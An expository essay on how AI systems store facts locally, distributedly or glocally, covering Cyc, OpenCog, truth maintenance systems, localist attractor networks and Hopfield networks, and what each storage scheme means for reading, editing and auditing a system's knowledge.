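# Local, global and glocal knowledge representation in AI systems, and how each can be inspected

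## Three ways to store a fact

Knowledge representation is the study of how AI systems can store knowledge. One of its older questions is how much of the system a single fact takes up. A database gives each fact its own entry. A neural network, which computes with many simple units and adjustable connections between them, usually spreads each fact across a great many connections, each of which also helps store other facts. Some systems store facts in both ways and link the two records. How a system stores facts affects how easily people can find out what it has learned, correct it, or check it from outside.

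A knowledge graph, which is a database of relations between things, stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as a triple: (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An engineer can print, change or delete that triple without affecting the one about the Colosseum. A language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" although nobody entered a triple. Training adjusted a very large number of numerical settings until the model got such completions right, and the same settings help it place the Colosseum in Rome. A third kind of system might have a node labeled "Eiffel Tower" that is linked to a pattern of activity across a network. Activating the node tends to activate the pattern, and activating enough of the pattern tends to activate the node.

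### Local, distributed and glocal

An *element* is the unit counted to measure how widely a system spreads a fact, such as a database entry, a node in a graph, a neuron or a weight. A *weight* is the strength of a connection between two neurons, and it persists after training. An *activation* is a value that the network computes for the current input and replaces when it processes the next one.

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A *local* representation uses one element for each entity, while a *distributed* representation uses a pattern over many elements, each of which helps represent many entities. Researchers often also call a representation local if it uses a handful of elements that hold little else.

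The definition of "distributed" requires facts to share storage as well as be spread across it. If a fact fills a hundred memory cells that no other fact uses, it is spread out, but erasing those cells loses only that fact. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises a 1991 analysis by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who considered this kind of spread too weak a criterion. His stronger criterion was that the same resources must represent different items, though he accepted that sharing comes in degrees.

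*Local, Global and Glocal Knowledge Representation* (Goertzel, Ikle and colleagues, 2014) classifies systems by how much of the system each piece of knowledge occupies. A local (or explicit) system stores each piece in a small percentage of its elements, a global (or implicit) system stores it as a pattern over a large percentage, and a *glocal* system combines the two. "Global" here roughly means "distributed", but classifying by share can give a different answer from classifying by overlap. If each fact uses one neuron in fifty and each neuron serves hundreds of facts, every fact is local by its share of the network but distributed by its overlap with other facts. Overlap matters more for inspection because it determines what else an engineer disturbs by altering the neurons behind one fact.

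Glocal storage requires both a local and a distributed record of an item, with a link between them. Goertzel, who co-wrote *Glocal memory* (2010), explains in an essay on the IEET website that eliciting either record tends to elicit the other. A language model with a separate database would not be glocal if neither could call up the other's record. Goertzel's example is the actress Jennifer Aniston, for whom OpenCog, his group's AI system, can have both a single node and a distributed pattern into which the network settles. Those records represent a concept, so to store the fact about the Eiffel Tower glocally, a system would also need both a local and a distributed record of the tower's relation to Paris.

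These words have different meanings in explainable AI. A "local" explanation accounts for a single prediction, a "global" one for the whole model, and a "glocal" one combines the two, as in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023).

### Stored facts and facts in use

In a database, a fact has much the same form whether or not anyone is using it. A triple stored on disk is still a triple when a query copies it into working memory. In a neural network, the stored form and the form in use differ in kind. The network stores weights, and the pattern of activations for Paris arises only when some input triggers it. As Hinton and colleagues put it, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The weights can recreate such a pattern, but each weight also helps to recreate many others, so nobody can point to where the memory of one item is stored.

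Storage and activation can each be local or distributed, and the two need not match. A 2009 text on downes.ca describes a small network with one hidden unit for each person in a set. The network stores what it knows about a man called Jake in the connections between his unit and the units for "burglar", "in his twenties", "high school" and the name of his gang. Only Jake's unit uses these connections, so the storage is local. But when his unit switches on, it activates property units that other people share, so the activation is distributed. Conversely, a neuron might respond only to the Eiffel Tower, while its response depends on thousands of weights in earlier layers that also process pictures of bridges and cranes. Finding that neuron would identify a local activation but would not show where the network stores the tower's location.

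A language model can also store a fact that it cannot produce in an answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts facts by whether a model has encoded them and whether it can produce them, with or without "thinking" (extra computation before the answer). The model can produce some encoded facts immediately and others only with thinking. When it cannot produce an encoded fact even with thinking, the paper calls this recall failure. The model also gets some facts right with thinking even though they pass no test for encoding, perhaps by combining other facts or making an educated guess, though the paper allows that its tests may have missed an encoding. Whether a model correctly answers a question about the Eiffel Tower is therefore weak evidence of whether it has stored that particular fact.

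### Symbolic or neural is a separate question

Symbolic systems work on explicit tokens, such as names and logical formulas, according to rules. Because databases are symbolic and local while the best-known neural networks are distributed, people often treat the two distinctions as one. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, keep them apart. Their examples are the usual ones: Cyc, a large symbolic knowledge base, on the local side, and the Hopfield network, a neural network that stores patterns across all its connections, on the distributed side. They add that one could in principle build localist systems from formal neurons and globalist systems from formal logic. All four combinations are possible:

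| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | A triple in a knowledge graph; Cyc | A concept defined by a set of features that other concepts share |
| **Neural** | A network with one unit per person; neurons wired as the nodes and links of a semantic network | A Hopfield network; a language model in which each weight serves many facts |

The network with a unit for Jake is one neural and local representation, and *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013) describes another. In it, neurons implement the nodes and links of a semantic network, a graph in which nodes stand for concepts and links for relations. The brain rarely creates or eliminates neurons, but its synapses can rewire, so neurons can stop implementing nodes that are no longer useful and start implementing new ones.

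Local units can also emerge from training. LibreTexts reports an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and then made versions of the network with one unit disabled. The more local the disabled unit's function, the more severe and specific the resulting failure. This result from one small network may not hold for large ones, but it refutes the assumption that neural networks must use distributed representations throughout.

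It is less clear that a representation can be both symbolic and distributed. LibreTexts argues that it can, because classic symbolic theories define a concept by its features, and one feature can be part of many concepts. If "stands in Paris" were a single shared feature, deleting it would remove the location of both the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. This counts as sharing by van Gelder's criterion, but each concept extends over only a few features, and each feature, unlike a weight, has a name that a person can read. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller present formal logic only as a possible example.

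Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed representations are one way to implement a semantic network in parallel hardware, not a competing theory. The Eiffel Tower would then be a single node in a diagram of the network and a pattern over many units in the machine that runs it.

### Why the scale matters

That double description complicates any claim that a system stores something "locally". Hinton and colleagues faced this difficulty in an objection from neurology. Distributed storage seems to conflict with the evidence that particular functions have particular places in the brain. In reply, they advocated representations that are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They argued that a system needs separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns occur inside the modules. Two mental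 images are therefore two patterns over the same module.

They applied the idea to the fact that chimpanzees like onions, with one module for the agent, another for the thing liked and a third group of units for the relation. In the running example, the first module would hold the pattern for the Eiffel Tower, the second the pattern for Paris and the third the pattern for "located in". The role of place is local, because it belongs to the second module. Paris is distributed within that module, because all of its units help represent the city, and a different pattern across the same units represents Rome. The fact itself is stored in the connections through which the pattern for the tower evokes the pattern for Paris.

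Whether a code is local also depends on what one counts as the item. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes several toy codes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe for the sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes. A code with one neuron for each coloured shape needs sixteen neurons, and a red circle is then local. A code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs only eight. Redness is now local, but a red circle is spread over two neurons, both of which also serve other objects. Four neurons are enough if their on-off states work like the digits of a binary number, but then neither redness nor the red circle has its own neuron. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) claims more generally that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers.

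Even the list of elements can depend on the choice of axes. A network's activations form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron, and the axes used to write a vector are its *basis*. Suppose the Eiffel Tower activates two neurons equally, giving a vector of about (0.7, 0.7). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same vector into (1, 0), which lies along a single axis. Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed" because the geometry has not changed. It is less trivial for an inspector who examines neurons one at a time and does not know which rotation to apply.

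To call knowledge local, we have to specify which item of knowledge, which elements (such as layers or weights) and which part of the system we mean. If a forty-layer model's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location depended on only one layer, the fact would be local among layers. An engineer who wanted to change the fact might still have to deal with millions of weights in that layer, and there may be none that are used only for this fact.

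### Reading, changing and auditing

*Reading* a system means working out what it has learned from its internal state. To do this, an inspector must know which elements to look at and how to translate their state into a statement. A knowledge graph's layout provides both, since it specifies that the third entry of the triple is the place. For a neural network, Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that if each neuron stood for one interpretable variable, an inspector could list the variables by listing the neurons. If every neuron helps to encode several variables, the inspector starts without knowing what the variables are or how the network encodes them.

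Even local storage can be misread. Hinton and colleagues granted that a dedicated unit acts as a "handle", which makes it easier to name a concept and to know what the parts of the system stand for. But they warned that this understanding is often illusory if the system's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions among units. For example, a node labeled "Eiffel Tower" may have little influence on the system's answers about the tower.

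To change a fact, an engineer has to update every record that can produce the old answer and leave unrelated facts as they were. Other facts should change too, and these changes are called *ripple effects*. For example, if the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, it would also be in Italy. Overwriting one triple meets the first two requirements well if it has no duplicates. But the engineer must also change any separate triple that puts the tower in France, unless the system derives the country from the city. In a distributed store, even changing the original fact is difficult, because the weights that produce the old answer also support other answers. A glocal store has a local and a distributed record of the same item, and either tends to evoke the other, so the fact may remain recoverable if an engineer deletes only one.

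*Auditing* is an examination, by people who did not build the system, of the knowledge it contains or what it has been trained to do. Auditors need enough access to test the developer's account, including the labels on any nodes. They also need to search the whole system, because they may have to find things that nobody thought, or wished, to mention. Reading, by contrast, can start from a question somebody already has, such as where the system places the Eiffel Tower. According to Bau, researchers at the AI company Anthropic want good reason to believe that a model will never deliberately deceive, and hope to get it by listing all the model's features (the properties of the input that it represents). Showing that a system does not contain something requires a search that would have found it, whereas a single example is enough to show that it does. An auditor with full access to a knowledge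 graph can scan every row, but must then consider what the system's rules could derive from those rows. Questioning a language model is not enough to show that a fact is absent, because a fact missing from its answers may still be in its weights.

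## One place for each fact

In 1984, Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd set out to write down common sense, statement by statement, in a language a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) recalls that they saw little chance of success but no alternative to trying. Their project, Cyc, became a standard example of local storage in a symbolic system. An engineer with access to Cyc's knowledge base can find a statement, read it, see where it came from and withdraw it, though withdrawing it is harder than it sounds.

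### From entry to withdrawal

Cyc stores knowledge in units called *assertions*. The *Glossary* from Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, describes an assertion as a sentence in the logical language CycL combined with a truth value and a *microtheory*, a context whose assumptions the sentence shares. The running example in simplified CycL is (locatedIn EiffelTower Paris), which might belong to a microtheory about present-day geography.

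When a user enters this sentence, Cyc checks first that it is grammatical and then that it makes sense. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the second check with the relation biologicalMother. Other assertions require its first argument to be an animal and its second to be a female animal, so Cyc rejects the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number". A similar constraint could stop a user from entering a Tuesday as the Eiffel Tower's location.

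Cyc then converts the sentence into a standard form for storage. Two sentences with different wording but the same logical content get the same stored form, which removes one source of duplicates. Duplicates can still occur because the same sentence can appear in two microtheories as two assertions, and an engineer who corrects one must also find the other. Cyc also records which user or program stated each assertion, and when.

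An index makes the fact easy to find. UT Austin's course notes *Reason Maintenance* describe indexing a database by relation and by argument, so that a search can find the example under "located in", the tower or Paris. *The Cyc Knowledge Base* describes Cyc's store as a "sea of assertions", in which no assertion is more "about" one of its terms than another. With such an index, an inspector can look up Paris and list every stored assertion that mentions it.

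A user asks where the tower is by replacing Paris with a variable, as in (locatedIn EiffelTower ?PLACE), and Cyc searches for values that make the sentence true. It finds them in stored assertions or derives them using rules. Cyc applies a *forward* rule as soon as its conditions hold and stores the conclusion as a new assertion. It applies a *backward* rule only when needed to answer a query. The user can then open a browser that lists the facts and rules behind an answer or, if the query failed, shows what Cyc tried.

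An engineer withdraws an assertion with an operation called "unassert", which Cyc can log in a file along with other changes. Cycorp's *KE Text* describes a text format for entering, withdrawing and renaming many items in one batch.

OpenCog keeps explicit knowledge in the Atomspace, a graph whose nodes and links have types. It can store the example as a concept node for the tower, another for Paris, a predicate node for "located in", and a link that joins the three. Links can also connect other links, so the graph can hold a statement about a statement. Each node or link can have a truth value, usually two numbers, one for the strength of the claim and one for the confidence that the evidence warrants. Nodes and links can also have attention values, which spread between connected items and guide what OpenCog processes or keeps in memory.

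Numerical truth values let a system store uncertain facts, but a number alone doesn't show what evidence it came from. Suppose nine of ten reports place a statue in Paris, and the system stores a strength of 0.9. An engineer later learns that one report was forged. If the forged report favored Paris, the strength should fall to eight ninths, or about 0.89; if it was the dissenting one, the strength should rise to 1. The engineer can't tell which change is correct from the stored 0.9, so the system also needs a record of the reports. It needs a similar record even when every statement is simply true or false.

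### Why a deleted conclusion comes back

Consider a knowledge base with four statements:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. Paris is in France.
3. If X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z.
4. The Eiffel Tower is in France.

A user entered the first three statements, and the system derived the fourth from them. If an engineer deletes only statement 4, the system will derive it again the next time it applies the rule. To prevent this, the engineer has to remove one of the other three, and each choice has side effects. Removing statement 2 also stops the system from inferring that the Louvre is in France, and removing statement 3 stops every inference of this kind.

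The opposite problem arises if the engineer moves the tower to Rome and replaces statement 1. Statement 4 is now false, but it remains in the database because nothing in its row links it to the deleted premise. The system could discard everything it has derived and rerun its rules, but UT Austin's *Implementing Retraction* calls this inefficient because one retraction is likely to have limited effects.

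Jon Doyle proposed a better method in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT, which he published the following year. In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), a survey of the work that followed, McAllester credits Doyle with the idea of a separate module that maintains a problem solver's beliefs. Doyle called it a *truth maintenance system*. In the version UT Austin describes, the module lists the sets of statements that justify each derived statement. It also lists, for every statement, the others it helps to support. Statement 4 has one justification, the set {1, 2, 3}, and statement 1 has statement 4 on its list of dependents.

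When the engineer retracts statement 1, the module follows that list to statement 4, whose only justification included statement 1. It retracts statement 4 and then checks whatever depended on it. Statements 2 and 3 and the Louvre's location stay. Some systems mark a retracted statement OUT instead of erasing it, and mark it IN again if the premise returns. This saves work, but an engineer who wanted to delete the information would have to remove the OUT entries too.

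Now suppose that another user had entered "The Eiffel Tower is in France" directly. Statement 4 would then have two supports, and it would remain when statement 1 is removed. In Cyc, an assertion can rest on both a person's entry and a deduction. Keeping statement 4 is correct bookkeeping, because nobody has withdrawn the second user's claim. But the engineer who changed the tower's location has to look for that claim, and the justifications show where it is.

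The database also needs a constraint to prevent circular support. Suppose it has one rule that anything in France falls under French law, and another that anything under French law is in France. After statement 1 is removed, "the tower is in France" and "the tower falls under French law" could keep each other in the database. McAllester's specification prevents this by forbidding any two statements from appearing in each other's chain of reasons.

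A *non-monotonic* system can adopt a conclusion by default, unless it has evidence against it. For example, it might conclude that a museum is open today unless it has a notice of closure. Deleting the notice would then lead the system to conclude that the museum is open, so an engineer can't assume that deleting a statement will only remove beliefs.

Someone who wants to remove a conclusion permanently needs to know every set of premises that would bring it back. The *assumption-based* truth maintenance system, which Johan de Kleer developed in the 1980s, computes these sets in advance and keeps only the minimal ones. McAllester points out that their number can grow exponentially. For example, if a conclusion takes 20 steps and each step can use either of two premises, there are 2^20 minimal sets, or about a million. Removing the conclusion takes much less work than listing the sets, because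 withdrawing both premises for any one step is enough, but an engineer would have to understand the structure of the argument to see that.

Cycorp's *Truth Maintenance System* explains that Cyc records the supports of each deduction and often rechecks them immediately after a change. But some supports stand for the result of a specialized procedure, and Cyc rechecks certain ones only when a user asks. Until then, Cyc can keep a conclusion after the reason for it no longer holds. According to Cycorp's glossary, a single support of this type can also stand for thousands or millions of justifications that would be impractical to write out. Cyc's record of reasons is therefore useful to an auditor, but it isn't a complete proof of every entry. When engineers edit a fact in a neural network, consequences of the old fact can also remain, and the engineers have no list of justifications to help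 find them.

### What a complete listing leaves out

An auditor who reads every row of a knowledge base may see only a small part of what it implies. A line of 100 people, each the parent of the next, can be stored as 99 parent statements. Two rules, that parents are ancestors and that an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor, then imply 4,950 statements about who is an ancestor of whom. Other rules imply statements without end. If every animal has a biological mother who is also an animal, then each mother has a mother, and so on indefinitely. Backward rules exist partly because no system could store every statement that such rules imply.

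Asking the system about one conclusion at a time avoids the long list but can miss things. McAllester describes a common procedure that passes truth labels from statement to statement, using one constraint at each step. For constraints in a standard form, its running time is proportional to their total size, but it doesn't find everything that follows from them. Suppose the knowledge base contains "if the lifts are running, the tower is open" and "if the lifts are not running, the tower is open". Together these statements imply that the tower is open, but neither does so alone. If the system doesn't know whether the lifts are running, the procedure returns "unknown". Finding every such consequence is coNP-complete, so researchers expect no method to be efficient in all cases. A failed query therefore gives an auditor weaker evidence of absence than a search through the rows, though that search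 covers only what somebody stored.

Entries that look correct individually can also produce false conclusions when combined. Matuszek and colleagues show how Cyc represents Martin Luther's burning of a papal document in 1520. The encoding distinguishes the copy that burned from the text as a work, because otherwise Cyc would infer that the work no longer existed. An inspector could read a careless version of the entry, "Luther burned the papal bull", and find nothing wrong, because the error would appear only when Cyc applied a rule about burning to it.

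### What a label contributes

Readers also see meaning in a knowledge base that the system may not have. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving a program's main loop a name like UNDERSTAND, which assumed what they needed to show. According to a later essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, excerpted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he recommended calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether it still convinced anyone.

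The same test works on stored facts. Cyc gives each item in its knowledge base a permanent identifier, and its engineers can rename terms, so they could replace biologicalMother with G0034 without changing any inference. A reader would then have to work out the meaning from the surrounding assertions. Matuszek and colleagues list three for this relation: nothing is its own biological mother, the first argument is an animal, and the second is a female animal. "Paternal grandmother" also satisfies all three. More assertions would separate the two relations, for instance that an animal's biological mother is one of its parents, and the strength of a system like Cyc is that people can keep adding them. But the system can use only the meaning those assertions provide, even if the English name suggests more to a reader.

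Critics of OpenCyc, the subset of Cyc that Cycorp released for free, complained that most of its relations had few facts attached and lacked rules to spell out their meaning. Matuszek and colleagues accept that the complaint has some merit, but reply that the constraints on arguments and the hierarchy of categories already encode a great deal of knowledge. These constraints and categories do restrict what users can say, though they give an auditor less help in predicting what the system will conclude.

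### The cost of coverage and upkeep

By 2006, Cyc contained more than 2.2 million assertions about more than 250,000 terms, after roughly 900 person-years of work. That is about 2,400 assertions per person-year, or around ten per working day. People also had to maintain what they had entered. Matuszek and colleagues mention concepts that had to be reworked as more knowledge was added, and Lenat describes having to build tools just to browse and edit so large a store. Facts also change, so someone has to update the entry for a city's mayor when a new mayor takes office.

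Cycorp kept adding to Cyc, and its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) claims tens of millions of rules after 35 years. That figure is promotional and may not count the same things as the 2006 total. Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp still listed its executives on its website in May 2025. Sowa (2026), in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, contrasts Cyc's hand-coding with his own group's work, which derives symbolic knowledge from existing sources and now also uses language models. This method takes less work per fact, but somebody still has to check the facts, as with any knowledge base that researchers extract from a language model.

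*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) dates the original OpenCog system to 2008–2021 and presents OpenCog Hyperon as its successor, whose knowledge representation and programming language were still being designed. The plan still centers on typed nodes and links. Goertzel reports that OpenCog and its predecessors supported some practical applications, but that experiments with them aimed more at understanding the problems of general intelligence than at impressive results. Neither project has shown that people can write down common sense and keep it current at the scale Lenat had in mind.

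### One unit for each memory

Neural networks can also store items locally. The clearest demonstrations use *attractor networks*, which start from a partial or noisy pattern and move step by step toward a stored one. In a standard attractor network, each connection helps store several patterns. Zemel and Mozer (2001), in *Localist Attractor Networks*, observe that training such a network is slow and often creates "spurious" attractors, stable patterns that nobody meant to store. They knew of no procedure that could reliably find weights to store an arbitrary set of patterns.

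Their alternative gives each memory its own unit, with a position *w* in the space of possible patterns and a strength *π*. At each step, the network computes how active each unit *i* should be, given the current state *y*:

*q_i = π_i · exp(−|y − w_i|² / 2σ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all units)*

A unit is more active when it is strong and close to the current state, and the width *σ* determines how quickly its influence falls with distance. The next state is a mixture of the original input and the activity-weighted average of all the positions. The network also recalculates *σ* as it runs, and *σ* shrinks as the state nears one memory. This strengthens that memory's pull and usually prevents the network from settling between two memories.

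Storing a memory now means adding a unit and setting its position, and deleting one means removing its unit. Zemel and Mozer call the wiring procedure "trivial", and their simulations produced few spurious attractors. But the network needs one unit per memory, even when the memories are combinations of the same parts, a structure that a distributed network could exploit. *Analog-symbolic memory that tracks via reconsolidation* (2008) extends the approach to a memory whose attractors shift as concepts change and that can exchange contents with a symbolic store.

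The memories in such a network still affect one another. Suppose three units of equal strength lie on a line, with Paris at −1, Rome at 1 and Milan at 1.5, and the width is 1. If the network starts from an ambiguous cue at 0, Paris and Rome are equally close, and each gets an activity of about 0.39. Milan gets about 0.21, which moves the next state to about 0.32, toward Rome. Without Milan, the state would stay at 0. Zemel and Mozer call this a *gang effect* and consider it a virtue, because psychologists see similar effects in human memory. An inspector who deletes the Milan unit can therefore change the answer to a question about Paris or Rome, although both of those records are intact.

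Hinton and colleagues warned that, because of such interactions, understanding a hand-wired network can be "illusory". They added that if activity spreads from one concept's unit to its neighbors, a local network is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed one, because activating a concept switches on many units in both.

They also doubted that a network with fixed wiring could find a suitable unit for each new concept. Suppose a million units each connect at random to 10,000 others. The chance that a given unit connects to six particular units is (1/100)^6, or one in a trillion, so the chance that any of the million does is about one in a million. A brain that mainly adjusts existing connections can't avoid this problem, but engineers can by creating the connections they need, as Zemel and Mozer do.

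The psychologist Mike Page nevertheless defended local units as models of human memory in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto* (2000). His localist models can have distributed patterns at their input, as long as some other layer has units that stand for whole items. He claimed, among other advantages, that such a network can learn a new item without overwriting old ones by committing a fresh unit to it. In a reply printed with the article, David Plaut and James McClelland objected that localist modelers specify in advance what each unit represents, when a theory of learning should explain how a network discovers useful representations. Their objection also matters for inspection, because an inspector can trust the labels in a localist network mainly where a designer assigned the units and kept their roles fixed. If a network learns its own representations, the inspector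 has to find out by experiment what each unit does.

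## One pattern across many elements

Zemel and Mozer gave each memory its own unit to avoid the problems of standard attractor networks. The best known of these standard networks is the *Hopfield network*, which the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He wanted a memory that could find an item from part of its contents. For example, it should retrieve a reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier from the second author's name and the year, even with the name misspelled. The Hopfield network can do this kind of retrieval, but it has no entry or unit that an engineer could remove to delete one memory.

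### Two memories in eight units

Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and one weight connects each pair of units, which makes 28 weights. The network will store two patterns:

- A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The storage rule multiplies the values that each pair of units has in A. The product is 1 if the two units agree and −1 if they differ. The rule then does the same for B, and the weight is the sum of the two products: *w_ij = A_i·A_j + B_i·B_j*. The 28 pairs fall into four groups:

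| Example pair | Product from A | Product from B | Weight | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Units 1 and 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Units 1 and 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Storing each pattern changed all 28 weights, but 16 of them are now zero because the two products cancel. Someone who finds a zero weight between units 1 and 2 might wrongly conclude that neither pattern involved that pair.

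To recall a memory, the network updates its units one at a time, in random order. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them and adds up the results. It takes the value 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Suppose the network starts from a copy of A in which unit 1 has flipped to −1. Unit 1 has non-zero weights only to units 3, 6 and 8, so its total is 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) + (−2)·(−1) = 6. Because this total is positive, unit 1 returns to 1. The totals of the other seven units already match their current values in sign, so those units don't change and the network restores A, whichever unit updates first.

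Hopfield showed that a network with symmetric weights must eventually settle, because every change of a unit lowers an energy he defined. For this network, the energy is minus the sum of *w_ij·s_i·s_j* over all pairs, where *s_i* is the current value of unit *i*. The damaged copy of A has an energy of −12 and A itself has −24, the lowest possible for this network.

B and the reverses of A and B also have an energy of −24. Reversing a pattern changes the sign of every unit but leaves the product of each pair of units the same, so storing A produces the same weights as storing its reverse. An inspector could run this network from all 256 possible states and find its four stable ones, but could not tell from the weights which two somebody had stored.

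An engineer who has a copy of B can remove it by subtracting its products, which leaves *w_ij = A_i·A_j*, exactly the weights of a network that had only ever stored A. Without a copy, the engineer could try to get the network to recall B first. That would succeed in a network this small, but in one storing more memories for its size, the recalled copy might contain errors. If one unit in the copy is wrong, the subtraction doubles B's contribution to that unit's seven weights instead of removing it. Deleting weights can't remove B alone. A and B contributed equally to each of the 12 non-zero weights, so deleting any of them weakens both memories by the same amount, and deleting a zero changes nothing.

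### When the network is full

A and B interfere very little because they agree on four units and differ on four. When the network is in state A, A's products push each unit toward its correct value with a strength of 7, and B's products push the other way with a strength of 1. Random patterns overlap by chance, so each stored pattern adds some noise to the recall of the others. In a network of *N* units with *p* patterns, the correct push is about *N* and the noise is typically about the square root of *p·N*, so reliability depends on the ratio of patterns to units.

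Hopfield tested this in simulations with 100 units. With 5 random patterns stored, the network almost always recalled each one exactly. With 15, it recalled about half with fewer than five wrong units, but ended in states very different from the rest. He concluded that recall errors become severe at about 0.15*N* patterns.

*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) describes a more precise theory, which Sompolinsky developed with Daniel Amit and Hanoch Gutfreund. In a large network of *N* units, the exact patterns stop being stable once more than *N*/(2 ln *N*) are stored. The network remains useful up to about 0.14*N* patterns, because new stable states appear close to the stored patterns, with a small fraction of units wrong. Above that limit, the fraction of wrong units jumps to one half, the same as guessing. By these formulas, exact recall in a network of 10,000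 units ends at about 540 patterns, and useful recall ends at about 1,400.

A full database can refuse the next entry and keep the others, but adding patterns to Hopfield's network beyond its limit makes every stored pattern irretrievable. Hopfield found that capping the weights, for example at −3 and 3, avoids this. The network then keeps its recent memories, and the old ones fade as newer patterns overwrite their contributions to the weights.

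An overloaded network can still contain evidence of the patterns it stored. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units and found that none was stable. But the network changed more slowly at first when he started it from a stored pattern than from an unfamiliar one, and this difference was usually enough to distinguish them. Someone who already had a copy of a pattern could therefore often detect that the network had stored it, although running the network would not have recovered the pattern.

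Better learning rules raise the limit. Sompolinsky reports that Elizabeth Gardner and her coworkers found that suitable weights can make up to 2*N* random patterns stable. But finding such weights usually takes repeated passes through all the patterns, whereas Hopfield's rule uses each pattern once. The weights would also no longer be a simple sum of products, so an engineer couldn't remove one pattern by subtracting its products.

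### What a network gains from sharing

Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that engineers should accept these difficulties because distributed codes do several useful things without extra mechanisms. One is recall from partial content, which Hopfield had already demonstrated. A person asked to name an intelligent actor who is also a politician can think of someone even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer stores items at addresses, so it has to search for the best match. In a distributed network, the description switches on some of the units in a stored pattern, and their connections switch on the rest.

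They also pointed out that a network with distributed patterns generalizes what it learns to similar things. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training adjusts the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern, and many of those units also belong to the gorilla pattern, so the network's output for gorillas shifts toward liking onions too. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training reverses the change on the units common to all apes and leaves it on the units particular to chimpanzees. In a local network with one unit for each species, learning a fact about chimpanzees would change nothing about gorillas unless a designer added a process to pass it on.

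Cyc can make a similar inference with a rule, and it then records the premises. A distributed network keeps no such record, so its weights don't indicate that it was given the fact about chimpanzees but inferred the one about gorillas.

A distributed network can also acquire a concept without a new unit, because a concept is a stable pattern over existing units. Training can create a concept gradually, or split one into two by small changes to the weights. In a local scheme, a new concept requires a decision at some point to assign it a unit. Choosing the pattern for a distributed concept is difficult, because a random one would need large changes to the weights to have the right effects, and those changes would damage other knowledge.

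Their most surprising argument concerns precision. Specifying the position and orientation of an edge in space takes six numbers. A local code divides the space of possibilities into small cells and gives each cell a unit, so it needs a million units to distinguish ten values of each number. In *coarse coding*, each unit responds to a large zone that overlaps many others, and the network represents an edge by the set of zones that contain it.

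One way to measure the accuracy of this code is to count how often the set of active units changes as a point moves along a straight line through the space. The set changes each time the point enters or leaves a zone, so the code is more accurate if the line passes through more zones. If the zones have radius *r*, the line passes through every zone whose center lies within a distance *r* of it. Those centers lie in a tube around the line, and in *k* dimensions the tube's cross-section grows as *r^(k−1)*. With *n* units, the accuracy is therefore proportional to *n·r^(k−1)*. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less specific but makes the combination of active units 2^5, or 32, times more accurate.

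This works only if few features are present at once. When features are close together, each zone contains several of them, and different combinations switch on the same units. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, making zones about as wide as the spacing between features that occur together. Nearby features also activate similar sets of units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. This is useful for vision, where a slightly shifted edge usually calls for a slightly different response, but it seems a poor way to store arbitrary facts, since two towers that look alike can stand in different countries.

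They replied with a calculation about words and meanings, which are also paired arbitrarily. In their example, a middle layer of units connects spellings to features of meaning. Each middle unit responds to *w* different words and supports every feature that belongs to any of them. Each word activates *u* middle units, and a feature switches on only if all *u* support it. If a proportion *p* of words have a given feature, the chance that it switches on wrongly is

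*f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u*

Suppose each middle unit serves 40 words and each word activates 10 units, so there are a quarter as many middle units as words. The chance of an error is about 1 in 80,000 if a feature belongs to 1% of words, but about 85% if it belongs to 10%. Shared units can therefore store arbitrary pairs as long as each feature is rare.

### Mixed-up pairs and invented memories

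Suppose a network has one unit each for the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum, Paris and Rome. When it represents both buildings and their locations at once, all four units are active, and their activity doesn't show which building is in which city. Hinton and colleagues call this the *binding problem* and illustrate it with two dots, each with a horizontal and a vertical position. A database avoids the problem by storing items that belong together in one record.

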